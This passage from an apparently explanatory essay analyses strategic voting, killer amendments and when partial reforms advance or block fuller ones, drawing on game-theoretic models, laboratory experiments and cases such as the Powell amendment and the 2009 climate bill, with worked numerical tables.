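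The House faced the same choice the next year. It defeated the anti-segregation amendment, and Mackie finds that the legislators who had failed to vote strategically in 1956 now did so. The plain bill still failed. The Clarence Mitchell Papers' *1957-1960 Congressional Action on Civil Rights Legislation* records that the House struck out its enacting clause, the words that would have given it legal force. This was a different bill in a newly elected House, so its defeat doesn't settle what would have happened in 1956. But it makes the doubts about whether the plain bill had a majority then more plausible, and it shows that a reformer can make the right concession and still lose.

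### Explaining the vote at home

If northern Democrats did want the plain bill, they still had a reason to vote for the amendment. Denzau, Riker and Shepsle (1985) observe in *Farquharson and Fenno* that some legislators apparently voted strategically on the Powell amendment while others, equally able to do so, did not. They argue that legislators care both about getting results in the legislature and about the electoral rewards for taking a position. Legislators' votes therefore depend on what they believe about opinion in the legislature and among their constituents, and two members with the same policy preferences may vote differently because they have different constituents.

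A northern Democrat who voted against Powell's amendment might have been trying to save school aid, but her constituents would have seen a vote against desegregation. Although she could explain the agenda to them, a member who opposed desegregation could give the same explanation, and voters couldn't tell from the roll call who was telling the truth. People who can't tell a friend from an opponent may do reasonably well by punishing every vote against their cause, even if they occasionally punish a friend. So it seems unnecessary to attribute the legislators' behaviour to their constituents' irrational preferences, as Mackie says Riker does.

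The legislator's chance of being pivotal no longer cancels out of the calculation, because constituents punish her whether or not her vote was decisive. Suppose the plain bill is worth 10 to her and voting against the amendment would do her 2 worth of harm at the next election. She should vote against the amendment only if she has more than a 20% chance of deciding the result.

She would also rather somebody else did it. Suppose 17 northern Democrats have to vote against the amendment to save the bill, and all of them face these payoffs. If nobody else votes against it, a member who does would lose 2 and achieve nothing. If exactly 16 others do, her vote is decisive and she should join them. There are therefore two Nash equilibria, one where nobody votes against the amendment and one where all 17 do, meaning nobody can do better by changing only her own vote. The members could end up in the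 worse one simply because each expects the others to vote for the amendment.

In *Sincere versus sophisticated voting when legislators vote sequentially*, Groseclose and Milyo model legislators who care about both the policy and how they vote, and who can change their votes after seeing how others have voted. The result is even less hopeful, since the only possible equilibrium has everyone voting as if her vote were not decisive. In the school-aid example, all the northern Democrats would then vote for the amendment, although each would gladly accept a loss of 2 for a bill worth 10.

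Mackie argues that the 1957 vote "destroys" Riker's explanation, because the same legislators had apparently found a way around their constituents within a year. The objection is serious, since those constituents cared no less about desegregation in 1957. A defender of Riker could reply that the 1956 vote, unlike the 1957 vote, came four months before an election, and that by 1957 members could point to a recent example of the danger. In May 1960, another election year, the House adopted a Powell amendment to a new school construction bill by 218 to 181, according to Voteview. The House therefore adopted the amendment in both election years and rejected it in 1957. Three votes on different bills are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that members worried about how the vote would look.

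More recent evidence also suggests that legislators rarely sacrifice their standing at home to secure a result. An earlier paper claimed that US senators whose names come early in the alphabet use their place in the roll call to defect from their party. Zelizer (2025), in *How Widespread is Strategic Partisan Voting in Congress*, looked for the same pattern in recent Congresses, the House and three state legislatures and found no evidence of it. Zelizer also compared senators' votes on some of the most prominent bills of the past two decades with their constituents' opinions, and found no case of a senator casting a pivotal vote against constituents' views. These findings suggest that a reform strategy shouldn't rely on legislators casting a decisive vote that their supporters will hate, although they come from single roll calls and so don't test whether senators look ahead from an amendment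 to a bill.

### Do people look ahead in the laboratory?

Even in experiments without constituents, where participants are paid according to which option wins, people don't reliably work backwards from the final vote. *Results on Sophisticated Voting in an Experimental Setting* (Herzberg and Wilson, 1988) reports a series of experiments with a simplified agenda that tested the common assumption that decision makers use sophisticated strategies. The results contradicted the claim that such behaviour is ubiquitous.

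In another laboratory experiment, on dividing up benefits, nearly half the rounds were consistent with sophisticated voting when the payments were large enough. Participants who were better at backward induction were no more likely to vote this way, though they were more likely to understand the power of setting the agenda. So difficulty with the reasoning is probably not the only reason participants don't always vote this way. A participant may understand the agenda and still doubt that the others will vote as the theory predicts.

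People sometimes look ahead in ways that the theory leaves out. Fischbacher and Schudy, in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, had committees vote on a known series of separate proposals. Selfish voters who reasoned backwards would not trade votes. Nobody would have a reason to return a favour on the last proposal, so nobody would do a favour on the one before it, and so on back to the start. The participants traded votes anyway, forming coalitions that favoured the early proposals. The experiment did not involve rival versions of one bill, but it suggests that when people bargain over a reform, helping somebody now may bring support later, even if self-interest does not guarantee it.

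### How common are killer amendments?

A killer amendment is one that causes a bill with majority support to fail. Legislators often accuse each other of proposing them. In *"Killer" Amendments in Congress*, Wilkerson (1999) examined 76 alleged examples from the two Congresses between 1993 and 1996 and could not attribute any bill's defeat to them.

Finocchiaro and Jenkins searched a much longer period, from 1953 to 2004. The House defeated 134 measures on a recorded final vote in those years, but had amended only 26 of them by roll call. To narrow these down, they used NOMINATE scores, which place legislators on a two-dimensional map according to their voting records. A killer amendment should bring in a second issue, so the votes on the amendment and the bill should divide the map differently. After checking the remaining cases against contemporary accounts, they concluded that at most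 five, including the Powell amendment, were likely killers.

A second example was a pair of pro-labour amendments to a sugar bill in 1974. Some Republicans would not support the bill with the new worker protections, and it lost by 209 to 175. In 1983 liberal Democrats withdrew their support from a government spending bill because of an amendment restricting the use of health-benefit funds for abortion, and that bill failed too. Constituents have strong opinions on labour rights and abortion and can understand a vote on them without knowing the agenda, which fits the argument about explaining votes at home.

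The older examples are similar. *Investigating the Incidence of Killer Amendments in Congress*, a 2003 article in the Journal of Politics, examines why some killer amendments succeed although theory suggests they should always fail, and adds two cases from the years after the Civil War. Finocchiaro and Jenkins note that all five cases scholars had identified by 2006 concerned race. In one of them, involving a bill to fund the College of William and Mary, Congress voted on the original version two months after an amendment had killed the bill. Congress held no such vote for most suspected killer amendments, including Powell's.

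The small number of killer amendments is consistent with legislators looking ahead, because if they all voted sophisticatedly, every such amendment would fail and researchers would find none. But Wilkerson also found that identifiable strategic voting was extremely rare, which makes it unlikely that foresight is defeating large numbers of them. Strategic voting is hard to identify, though, because a researcher has to know what a legislator really wants before calling a vote insincere. *Sophisticated Voting in Supermajoritarian Settings* gives this difficulty as one reason the evidence for sophisticated voting in legislatures is sparse.

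A simpler explanation is that party leaders keep the situation from arising. They can keep a vulnerable bill off the floor or refuse to allow the dangerous amendment, and in either case there is no roll call for researchers to count. The successful killer amendments that Finocchiaro and Jenkins identified all date from before the mid-1980s, after which the majority party tightened its control over amendments. In 2025 the House Rules Committee, which the speaker controls, barred all amendments on about 84% of the measures it sent to the floor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Influence Shrinks as House Limits Members Power to Change Bills* (2026). On those measures, a member who wants a stronger bill can only accept or refuse the version her leaders chose.

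## When does a partial reform bring the full reform nearer, and when does it block it?

Once a legislature passes a weak bill, that bill becomes the status quo, which can make a later reform easier or harder to pass. In the rule for accepting or holding out, *q*1 and *q*0 are the chances of full reform after the partial reform passes and after it fails. A voter can't look these up, but she can estimate them by asking how the partial reform would affect the people whose consent the full reform needs. It may satisfy them, give their power to somebody else, change what they believe, or change how hard campaigners press them.

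### Today's agreement as tomorrow's status quo

*Dynamics of Policymaking* (Buisseret and Bernhardt, 2017) models a proposer who needs the consent of a veto player. The proposer could be a prime minister, and the veto player the median member of a legislature or a reluctant faction of the prime minister's own party. The proposer makes one offer, which becomes policy if the veto player accepts it. Otherwise the status quo continues. An election may then replace either of them, and whoever holds the two positions plays the same game once more, starting from the policy then in force.

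Suppose policies are points on a line and the status quo is 1. A radical who wants −5 proposes a policy, and a centrist who wants 0 can veto it. The centrist will accept anything at least as close to 0 as the status quo is, so the radical can get any policy from −1 to 1. If she cared only about today, she would propose −1.

In general, a veto player whose ideal policy is *r* will accept a move from a status quo *s* as far as 2*r* − *s*. The further the status quo is from his ideal, the further past that ideal the proposer can move policy. A partial reform makes him less dissatisfied with the status quo, which reduces how far she can move policy later.

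Now suppose the radical knows that she will still be the proposer after the election and that the new veto player will be a progressive who wants −2. If the policy is *y* before the election, she can get −4 − *y* after it. Leaving the policy at 1 lets her get −5, which is what she wants. Moving it to −1 puts it only one unit from the progressive's ideal, so she can then get no further than −3.

Suppose her loss in each period is the square of the distance between the policy and −5, and the loss after the election counts three times as much as the loss before it, perhaps because the election is soon and the policy chosen after it will last for years.

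| Policy today | Policy tomorrow | Loss today | Loss tomorrow, times three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | −5 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| 0 | −4 | 25 | 3 | 28 |
| −0.5 | −3.5 | 20.25 | 6.75 | 27 |
| −1 | −3 | 16 | 12 | 28 |

The total is (*y* + 5)² + 3(1 − *y*)², which is smallest at *y* = −0.5. The radical should therefore ask for less than the centrist would have given her. But refusing all change is the worst of the four options, even though she is certain to keep her position and face a friendlier veto player.

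A voter in a referendum usually can't choose −0.5. If the only options are −1 and 1, the radical should accept −1, because the loss is 28 rather than 36. Rejecting it would be better only if tomorrow counted more than five times as much as today.

The case for restraint also depends on her being fairly sure that the progressive will win the election. Suppose the next veto player will instead be a conservative who wants 2. The radical and the conservative want to move policy in opposite directions, so whatever she achieves today will stay in force, and she should take −1 now. If the next veto player could be either the progressive or the conservative, she should hold back only if the progressive's chance is above 8/9, or about 89%.

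Buisseret and Bernhardt call a proposer and a veto player aligned if there is some policy that both prefer to the status quo, and misaligned if there isn't. Their general result is that the prospect of an aligned pair in the future is a reason for today's proposer to hold back, while the prospect of a misaligned pair is a reason to press ahead. This is true even if the aligned pair would be hostile to her. Adding a reactionary proposer who wants 5 to the example gives four possible pairs:

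| Tomorrow's proposer | Tomorrow's veto player | Policy tomorrow | Radical's best policy today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical (−5) | Progressive (−2) | −4 − *y* | −0.5 |
| Radical (−5) | Conservative (2) | *y* | −1 |
| Reactionary (5) | Progressive (−2) | *y* | −1 |
| Reactionary (5) | Conservative (2) | 4 − *y* | 1 (no change) |

In the last row, surprisingly, the radical's total loss is higher if she reforms (316) than if she does nothing (228). A reform to −1 would make the conservative so unhappy that the reactionary could move policy to 5. If the radical leaves policy at 1, the reactionary can move it only to 3.

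This depends heavily on the proposer's power to make a single offer and extract everything the veto player will concede. If tomorrow's veto player could insist on his own ideal policy, the status quo would not affect the final policy, and the radical should take −1 today in all four cases. Real negotiations probably fall between these extremes, so the model is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

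### Opponents who offer reform, and opponents who look ahead

The same arithmetic can lead an opponent of reform to propose it. Suppose the reactionary is in office today and expects the radical and the progressive to take over. If he leaves policy at 1, the radical will move it to −5. If he moves it to −1 himself, she can only move it to −3. He should therefore propose −1, which is more reform than the radical would propose if she were in office today. Buisseret and Bernhardt prove that such reversals happen if the radical is likely to be the next proposer, a progressive is more likely than not to hold the veto, and the politicians care enough about future policy.

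Their main historical example is the Second Reform Act of 1867, in which a Conservative government gave the vote to many working-class men. They quote one historian, who called the Act "an early concession to public opinion", and cite another's argument that it postponed further reform for nearly twenty years. Parliament passed another Reform Act in 1884, but nobody can know whether it would have acted sooner if the Conservatives had resisted in 1867. The example does show that opponents of a larger reform may have their own reasons to support a smaller one, so their support doesn't prove that they have changed their minds.

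The Labour leader Hugh Gaitskell suspected something similar in 1958, when a Conservative government allowed people without hereditary titles to join the House of Lords for life. He objected to putting "a cloak of respectability" on an institution whose powers would not change. Forty years later the Conservative MP Andrew Tyrie wrote that his party's reforms had protected the Lords from those who wanted to abolish it. Michael Foot's left-wing abolitionists had the same worry when they helped defeat a Labour plan to reform the Lords in 1969.

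In most of Buisseret and Bernhardt's analysis, the veto player thinks only about today's policy. A centrist who looked ahead would behave very differently. In the original example, refusing the radical's offer means a policy of 1 today and −5 tomorrow, which gives him a loss of 1 + 75 = 76 by the same measure. He would rather accept −4 today, for a loss of 64, because the progressive would stop the radical from moving policy any further tomorrow. The radical's own loss falls from 27 to 4, so she no longer has any reason to hold back and can use the prospect of tomorrow's reform to get most of it now.

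The centrist would have done better without foresight. The radical would then have proposed −0.5 today and −3.5 tomorrow, and the centrist's loss would have been only 37. In a 2016 draft, Buisseret and Bernhardt also note that a centrist's own sophistication may hurt him. A reformer who expects a much stronger position after the next election should therefore first tell her opponents so, and refuse a small improvement only if they won't offer a larger one.

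There is little direct evidence for the model. Buisseret and Bernhardt predict that politicians will make their boldest proposals soon after an election, when the next chance to change policy is far away. They report that from 1974 to 2013, members of the US Congress introduced, on average, half of each two-year session's bills in the first seven months. But bills take time to pass, so members have reason to start early even if they never think about the next status quo.

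### Giving away too much in an early deal

A partial reform can also make later progress harder by giving the other side what it wanted. *Paths to the Frontier* (Acharya and Ortner, 2021) models two parties who search for improvements to an existing arrangement, as in trade or climate negotiations. Ideas arrive at random, each would make both parties better off, and both must consent to any change. The parties still reject some of these ideas, because an agreement that mostly benefits one party will rule out deals that the other would have liked more.

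Suppose the total available benefit is 1 and a party expects to get 0.4 of it by continuing to negotiate. A proposed deal would give the party 0.2 and its opponent 0.5. That would leave 0.3 to bargain over, and the party can expect 40% of this, or 0.12. Accepting is worth 0.32 and refusing is worth 0.4, so the party should refuse, even though the deal is better than the status quo. It would accept a deal that gave each side 0.2, because this would leave 0.6 to bargain over and be worth 0.44 to the party.

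For reformers, this suggests considering what their opponents would still want from them after a compromise. If a government needs reformers' votes to pass a budget, and they trade those votes for a minor change to the voting system, they have less to offer when they later seek a bigger one. Reformers who get a minor change without giving anything in return keep their bargaining power.

A party that worries about every precedent might never agree to anything. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) models two players who divide a fixed benefit in every period. Each can stay flexible or accept a small loss to commit to a demand. If their demands conflict, they lose that period's benefit. If both stay flexible, they repeat the last division they agreed on, so a player who concedes sets a precedent that the other can exploit.

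Pei proves that two very patient players can nevertheless commit to an equal split in almost every period, provided that the cost of commitment is tiny. If past agreements did not affect the status quo, players would demand everything whenever they committed. So the fear of setting a precedent doesn't have to produce deadlock and may even encourage moderate demands. However, Pei's result doesn't rule out other outcomes, and the two players in the model are equally strong, whereas a campaign group is usually weaker than the government it faces.

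### Reforms that change who decides

In Buisseret and Bernhardt's model, today's policy has no effect on who holds power tomorrow. But much of the point of electoral and constitutional reform is to change who holds power. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin give the example of an absolute monarchy whose ruling elite is considering a constitution. The elite would be better off under a constitutional monarchy, but the middle class would gain enough power to turn the country into a democracy.

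Suppose the elite gets 2 a year under absolutism, 4 under constitutional monarchy and 1 under democracy. If it grants the constitution, it has one good year and then democracy for ever. With a discount factor of *δ* a year, reform is worth

4 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*),

while keeping absolutism is worth 2/(1 − *δ*). The elite refuses reform if *δ* is above 2/3. At a discount factor of 0.5, for instance, reform is worth 5 to the elite and absolutism 4. At 0.9, reform is worth 13 and absolutism 20.

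This is a slippery-slope argument, and it is sound if the elite is right about the middle class. Everybody prefers constitutional monarchy to absolutism, but the country keeps absolutism because constitutional monarchy wouldn't last. In a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, the law professor Eugene Volokh uses the term "slippery slope inefficiency" for cases like this, where a good first step fails because some swing voters fear the next one. He suggests also asking how to make the next step less likely, so that people can agree on the first.

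In the example, whether the elite grants the constitution depends on how soon democracy is likely to follow. Suppose that after the first year of constitutional monarchy, the country has only some chance of becoming a democracy each year. An elite with a discount factor of 0.95 will then grant the constitution if that chance is below about 10.5%. Safeguards that slow later change, such as a two-thirds majority requirement, might therefore get a partial reform through, but they also delay the full reform.

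A reformer who wants democracy should draw the opposite conclusion from the elite's. A partial reform brings democracy nearer if it gives power to people who want further reform, even if it changes little else. But suppose the constitution gave power to rich merchants who liked constitutional monarchy best. They would have no reason to introduce democracy, and might defend the constitution against democrats more effectively than the king could have defended absolutism.

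The elite would gladly grant the second constitution but might refuse the first. So if well-informed opponents readily agree to a partial reform, that is some evidence that it won't lead to the full one. It isn't proof, because they may be impatient or mistaken, or may think that refusing would bring something worse. Their hostility doesn't prove that it will lead to full reform, either, because they may dislike the partial reform itself.

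Reformers' own supporters will accept a partial reform more readily if they believe it is a first step, but moderate opponents are easier to win over if they expect no further change. A campaign can't easily tell the two groups different things in public, and an honest one may have to rely on people who like the partial reform for its own sake.

In Leon's English example of a stepping stone, an initial extension of elite rights made it easier to grant the same rights to more people. The Second Reform Act of 1867 may have both delayed further reform and brought it nearer. It delayed reform if it satisfied people who would otherwise have demanded more, as Buisseret and Bernhardt's account suggests, but it also gave votes to men who could use them to ask for more. The seventeen-year gap before the next reform act, in 1884, is compatible with either effect being stronger.

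Fear of a second change can also protect a good arrangement. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) studies groups that use a voting rule to decide whether to replace that same rule. Each voter prefers the rule under which decisions are more likely to match her opinion. Gafni calls a rule self-maintaining if a group using it would never vote to replace it. Under one set of assumptions, where everyone's opinions are like independent coin tosses and indifferent voters may vote either way, dictatorship is the only self-maintaining rule in a broad class.

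The outlook is better if voters look ahead. Some may prefer a new rule to the present one but keep the present one because they expect the new rule to lead to a third that they like less. In computations with four and five voters, Gafni found rules that survive only for this reason and that score better on a standard measure of welfare than the rules that survive without foresight. Real electorates are much larger, but these voters reason in the same way as the elite. People can have good reasons to refuse an improvement, and whether an outsider should welcome their refusal depends on what they are protecting.

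### What people learn from a partial reform

Many people find out what a reform does to them only by living under it, though the discussion so far has assumed that they know what they want. Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik (1991) showed that this uncertainty creates a bias against reform, and *Walk the Line* (Jain, Majumdar and Mukand, 2013) builds on their work.

Suppose 100 workers vote on whether to open their country to trade. Forty know they will gain 10 each. Of the other sixty, twenty will also gain 10 each and forty will lose 8 each, but none of them can tell which group they will be in. On average, each of the sixty expects to lose 2, so the reform loses by 60 votes to 40. If the government introduced it anyway, sixty workers would gain and would then vote to keep it.

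Voters who refuse to try a reform never learn whether they would have liked it, while those who try it can repeal it if it disappoints them. This is a good argument for partial reforms that work as trials, such as changing the voting system for local elections first. People who feared the change may find that they benefit from it, which gives the full reform a majority it could not have won before.

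The trial has to resemble the full reform in whatever respect people are unsure about. Using AV would show British voters whether they mind ranking candidates, which the single transferable vote also involves, but it would teach them very little about coalition government under PR. A disappointing trial could also make people sceptical of electoral reform in general, even if the problem was peculiar to AV.

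Partial reform can also divide the people who would oppose full reform. Jain and colleagues describe work by Mathias Dewatripont and Gérard Roland (1992) on governments that need majority consent to lay off workers, where "divide-and-rule" tactics and partial reform can be the best strategy. For example, workers would vote down a plan to lay off two thirds of them, but a plan to lay off one third might pass with the votes of the rest. The government could later propose to lay off another third, with support from those whose jobs were still safe and perhaps from those already laid off, who had nothing more to lose. Workers who looked ahead would have reason to distrust the first plan, even if it spared their own jobs.

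Jain and colleagues show how a successful first stage of reform can make the second stage less popular. In their model, a reform moves workers from a declining sector into a growing one in two stages, and those left behind, if they are a majority, can tax the winners to compensate themselves.

This example again has 100 workers and leaves out any fall in wages for those left behind. Each winner gains 10, and as long as the losers are in the majority, they take half of that gain and share it equally. The second stage would turn another ten losers into winners.

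| | Modest first stage: 20 winners | Successful first stage: 45 winners |
|---|---|---|
| **A loser's income if reform stops** | 100 shared among 80, or 1.25 each | 225 shared among 55, or about 4.1 each |
| **Winners after the second stage** | 30, so the tax continues | 55, so the tax ends |
| **A loser's expected income if reform continues** | 2.5 | about 1.8 |

The losers vote to continue after the modest first stage but vote to stop after the successful one, because they want to protect their control over the tax. The second stage would raise total income by 100 in both cases. Jain and colleagues add that a government that is better able to tax and compensate can find it harder to complete a reform, because the losers have more to lose when they are outvoted.

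They offer this to explain a puzzling finding by the political scientist Susan Stokes that people in several countries, including Peru and Argentina, sometimes reacted to economic improvement with pessimism and opposition to the reforms. Because people reacted this way only sometimes, many other explanations are possible, and the summary of Stokes's work doesn't show that voters were thinking about their future control of taxes. But the general danger applies to electoral reform as well. A party that does well under a new voting system has a reason to oppose replacing it, and the better the party does, the more power it has to do so.

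### Does a win make campaigners go home?

A partial reform might also reduce the pressure for change more than it reduces the problem. In Buisseret and Bernhardt's model, the veto player becomes less dissatisfied because policy really has moved towards what he wants. People may instead stop paying attention because they think someone has dealt with the problem.

*Sticky Slopes* (Schraub, 2012) uses the term "sticky slope" for any case in which one victory for a social movement helps to block the next. One of the causes Schraub suggests is that passing one measure may exhaust the political will for more, because legislators feel they have given the group enough attention. People who have voted for a moderate measure may also find it easier to refuse a stronger one with a clear conscience.

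Courts can cite earlier reforms either for or against the next one, as two American cases on same-sex marriage show. In 2008 the California Supreme Court struck down the state's ban and cited earlier gay-rights laws as evidence that the state recognised gay people's equality. A year earlier, Maryland's highest court had upheld that state's ban, citing similar progress as evidence that gay people were not so politically powerless that they needed special protection from the courts. Schraub warns that such arguments against further reform are sometimes a pretext, used by people who would have opposed the next reform anyway. The number of times opponents cite an earlier victory is therefore a poor measure of how much harm it did.

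The demobilisation argument was prominent in the debate over the American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009 (the Waxman–Markey bill), which would have capped greenhouse-gas emissions and let companies trade permits. TheClean.org, a campaign group that opposed the bill from the left, asked whether the public would see it as a "win" that solved the problem, and how anyone would then mobilise people to demand the further steps needed. Schraub quotes the group, as do Buisseret and Bernhardt.

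Other environmentalists had additional reasons. Carbon Tax Center's *Action Alert* (2009) objected that:

- The bill would cut emissions to only 1–4% below 1990 levels by 2020.
- Permits would cost about $26 a ton after ten years, equivalent to 26 cents on a gallon of petrol.
- Emissions trading would create vested interests that would block future reforms.
- The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would lose its existing authority to regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act, and the bill would override some stronger state laws.

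In terms of the accept-or-hold-out rule, the first two objections are reasons to think that *v*, the value of the partial reform in itself, was low. The third is a reason to think *q*1 was low because, as in the case of the merchants, the bill would have given money and influence to companies with an interest in keeping it as it was. The fourth concerns *q*0, since the EPA could still act by itself without the bill. The group also thought that the coming climate talks in Copenhagen had created a sense of urgency in Congress, and it wanted legislators to start again with a carbon tax or something similar.

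Greenpeace (2009) opposed the climate bill "in its current form". Friends of the Earth's *Missed Opportunity as Climate Bill Moves Out of House* (2009) called it counterproductive and said the group would not support it unless Congress strengthened it substantially. Both groups at least left open the possibility of accepting a compromise.

The House passed the bill on 26 June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, with 44 Democrats against it and eight Republicans in favour, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Waxman-Markey Climate Bill*. It never passed the Senate, so nobody found out whether it would have demobilised the public or created the vested interests that its critics feared.

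Its failure is more informative about *q*0, because whatever caused it, reformers then had the chance to win something better. Congress did not pass a major climate law until the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which relied mainly on subsidies and tax credits, and it did not pass the carbon tax. The EPA kept its authority, but the Supreme Court narrowed it in 2022. This is only one case, but the urgency of 2009 did not produce a stronger bill within a few years.

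According to Legal Planet's *The Future of Climate Politics Pt 1* (2013), the political scientist Theda Skocpol blamed the bill's failure on growing polarisation, which had made Republicans hostile to any new environmental law, and on environmental groups that had concentrated on negotiating in Washington instead of building a grassroots movement. If she was right, the public was less mobilised than TheClean.org supposed. A win could not have demobilised a movement that hardly existed, though it might have prevented one from forming.

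Wins can also energise people. When the House passed the Brady Bill on gun control in 1991, campaigners were jubilant and expected more, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Political Momentum Slippery Slopes*. Charles Schumer, then a member of the House, said the National Rifle Association's "stranglehold" on Congress was broken. Congress enacted the Brady Act in 1993 and a ban on many assault weapons in 1994, so the momentum seems to have been real for a while. Congress let the ban expire in 2004.

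The argument that a partial reform demobilises campaigners is incomplete unless it compares victory with defeat. Campaigners may also stop after a defeat, perhaps more readily, because it suggests that their efforts are useless. The argument seems most plausible for a cause that depends on brief public attention, where the partial reform comes with a grand signing ceremony and its defects are hard to see. A movement with permanent staff, paying members and a clear next demand should be better able to keep campaigning after a partial victory.

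### What a voter has to estimate

Somebody deciding whether to support a partial reform could work through these questions, answering each both for the case where the reform passes and for the case where it fails:

- **Who will be able to propose the next change, and who will be able to stop it?** If they are likely to disagree about which way to go, today's policy will probably last, and she should take what she can get.
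- **How much will the people with a veto still want to change things?** Waiting helps only if their dissatisfaction with the status quo would make them accept a larger reform.
- **Who gains power or money from the partial reform?** People who want the full reform will use their gains to pursue it, while people who like the halfway point will defend it.
- **What will people find out?** A partial reform is a useful trial only if it resembles the full reform in the respects that people are worried about.
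- **What will the campaign be like in five years?** She needs an estimate of its members, money and public attention after a win and after a loss.
- **What else would the deal give away?** It may remove another route to the goal, as the 2009 bill would have done with the EPA's authority, or use up something that reformers could have traded for a larger change.
- **Why are opponents supporting or resisting it?** They may know something about where it leads, but they may also be wrong, or care only about the present vote.

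## Can a vote for a sure loser pay off later?

A voter who backs a candidate with no chance of winning gives up her small influence on today's result. She gains something in return only if other people see the vote totals and act differently because of them. A partial reform, by contrast, changes the law as soon as it passes, so its supporters gain something even if nobody learns anything from the vote.

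A voter who supports a sure loser because it is her favourite is voting sincerely, but her vote can still serve a strategic aim, as Downs recognised. The economist Thomas Piketty (2000) described three ways votes today can affect later elections. Other voters may change their opinion of a policy when they see how many people supported it. They may also learn which candidate is strong enough to back next time. And the main parties may change their platforms to attract votes that went elsewhere.

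### What other voters learn from the margin

Piketty's model has two periods. Voters choose between policies A and C in the first period, and policy B becomes available in the second. Nobody knows which policy is best, but each voter has a private signal, evidence that the others can't see. After the first vote, everybody sees the margin, works out what evidence the others probably had, and uses this to decide how to vote in the second period.

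For example, suppose a town is voting on whether to keep its high street open to cars (A) or close it completely to cars (C). Next year, somebody will propose closing it to cars on Saturdays only (B). The residents think the traffic is as likely to be harming people's health as not. Each resident has a 60% chance of noticing ill effects if the traffic is harmful, and a 40% chance of thinking she notices them if it isn't.

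Suppose 100 residents vote. Those who have noticed ill effects vote for C, and the others vote for A. Each vote for C multiplies by 1.5 the odds that the traffic is harmful, and each vote for A divides them by 1.5. Everyone will support the Saturday closure next year if the chance of harm is above 25%.

| Votes for C | Result today | Chance that traffic is harmful | Saturday closure next year |
|---|---|---|---|
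| 50 | Tie | 50% | Passes |
| 49 | A wins | 31% | Passes |
| 48 | A wins | 16% | Fails |
| 45 | A wins | 2% | Fails |

C loses with either 48 or 49 votes, but the 49th vote determines what happens next year. A vote for a loser can therefore be pivotal to a later outcome.

A resident who has noticed nothing might also vote for C because she would like quiet Saturdays. If her neighbours suspect that many people are doing this, they will learn less from C's total, so her vote will have less effect. She also risks closing the street completely. If that would leave her worse off by 6 and a Saturday closure would leave her better off by 3, she should vote for C only if her vote is more than twice as likely to decide next year's result as today's.

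Piketty's real example is the French referendum of September 1992 on the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union. About 51% voted yes. France would also have ratified the treaty with 65%, but the narrow margin made it much harder to believe that the public was enthusiastic about European integration. A voter who wanted the treaty but disliked the direction Europe was taking could have voted no to help narrow the margin. This would have been very risky, because France would have rejected the treaty if about one more voter in a hundred had done the same.

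A losing vote can also strengthen a candidate for later elections without changing anyone's mind about policy. In Folkestone and Hythe, Labour and Liberal Democrat voters failed to unite against the Conservative. A Labour supporter who expected this could have voted Labour to make it the obvious challenger next time. Finishing second seems to help. *Expressive Voting and Its Cost* (Pons and Tricaud, 2017) describes Anagol and Fujiwara's (2016) finding that candidates who come second are substantially more likely to run in and win a later election than those who come a close third.

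### What politicians learn

In a race between two parties, the result shows how many people preferred Left to Right, but not how many of Left's voters wanted it to go further. If some of them vote for a small party further to the left, the main parties learn more about the electorate. Castanheira shows that the main parties may then move towards the extremists, so their platforms end up some distance apart instead of both matching the median voter's views.

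This result holds only if the parties are opportunistic (they change their policies to win), they are unsure where the median voter stands, and there is another election. Modern parties spend a lot of money on polls, so they may not be very unsure. A vote can still add to what they learn from polls, because it is an actual choice and the voter may have given up some influence over who won to make it. But the parties can't see how much influence any particular voter thought she was giving up.

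In Joseph McMurray's *Voting as communicating*, which shares its title with Piketty's paper, politicians respond to votes for a less selfish reason. The winner wants to find the policy that is best for everybody, which lies somewhere between −1 (far left) and 1 (far right). Each voter has a hunch about where it is, and some voters' hunches are better than others'. If voters' expertise averages half the maximum and everyone votes for the candidate on the side of her hunch, the right-wing candidate's share in a large electorate will be about 50% plus 12.5 percentage points times the best policy's position. A right-wing winner with 52% of the vote should therefore choose a policy of 0.16, one with 55% should choose 0.4, and one with 60% should choose 0.8.

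When the model includes an extreme party, people with strong hunches can move policy further by voting for it, because the winner treats those votes as evidence that the best policy is more extreme. People with weak or moderate opinions have a reason to abstain, because the winner can't tell their votes from more confident ones and would move policy further than they want. McMurray calls this the "signaling voter's curse".

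Some evidence suggests that politicians respond to margins of victory. McMurray cites Faravelli and colleagues (2015), who found that members of the US Congress shift their votes in proportion to the last election's margin, and Peterson and colleagues (2003), who found shifts after results that the news media called mandates. But members may be responding to the change in opinion that produced the margin, which they would have noticed without the election result. The model also assumes that everyone ultimately wants the same thing. A Conservative who thinks that Green voters have different interests will not treat their votes as evidence about the best policy, though she might still worry about losing to them.

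### A party that prefers to lose

Voters can also learn from living under a policy. In *Ideology for the Future*, Izzo (2023) models a party that chooses certain defeat so that its rival will carry out a more radical policy and voters will find out whether they like it.

Suppose a voter's ideal policy is either −2 or 2, and she thinks there is a 62.5% chance that it is 2. Her best guess is therefore 0.5, and the party closer to that wins. If the left-wing party proposes 0.5, the right-wing party has to match it. If the left-wing party proposes a little less than 0, the right-wing party can go as far right as 1 and still win.

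The voter judges the policy by its results, which also depend on luck. In Izzo's model, the further a policy is from the centre, the larger the difference between the results she should expect if it suits her and if it doesn't, and the easier it is to tell this difference from luck. If luck affects results by a certain amount, a policy of 0.5 gives her a 50% chance of learning her ideal policy, and a policy of 1 makes it certain. At the next election, both parties will offer whatever policy she then thinks is best.

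The left-wing party wants a policy of −2 and is certain that this is also best for the voter. Its loss is the square of the distance between the policy and −2.

| | Left compromises | Left lets Right win |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy today** | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Chance that the voter learns her ideal** | 50% | 100% |
| **Left's loss today** | 6.25 | 9 |
| **Left's expected loss after the next election** | 3.125 | 0 |
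| **Total** | 9.375 | 9 |

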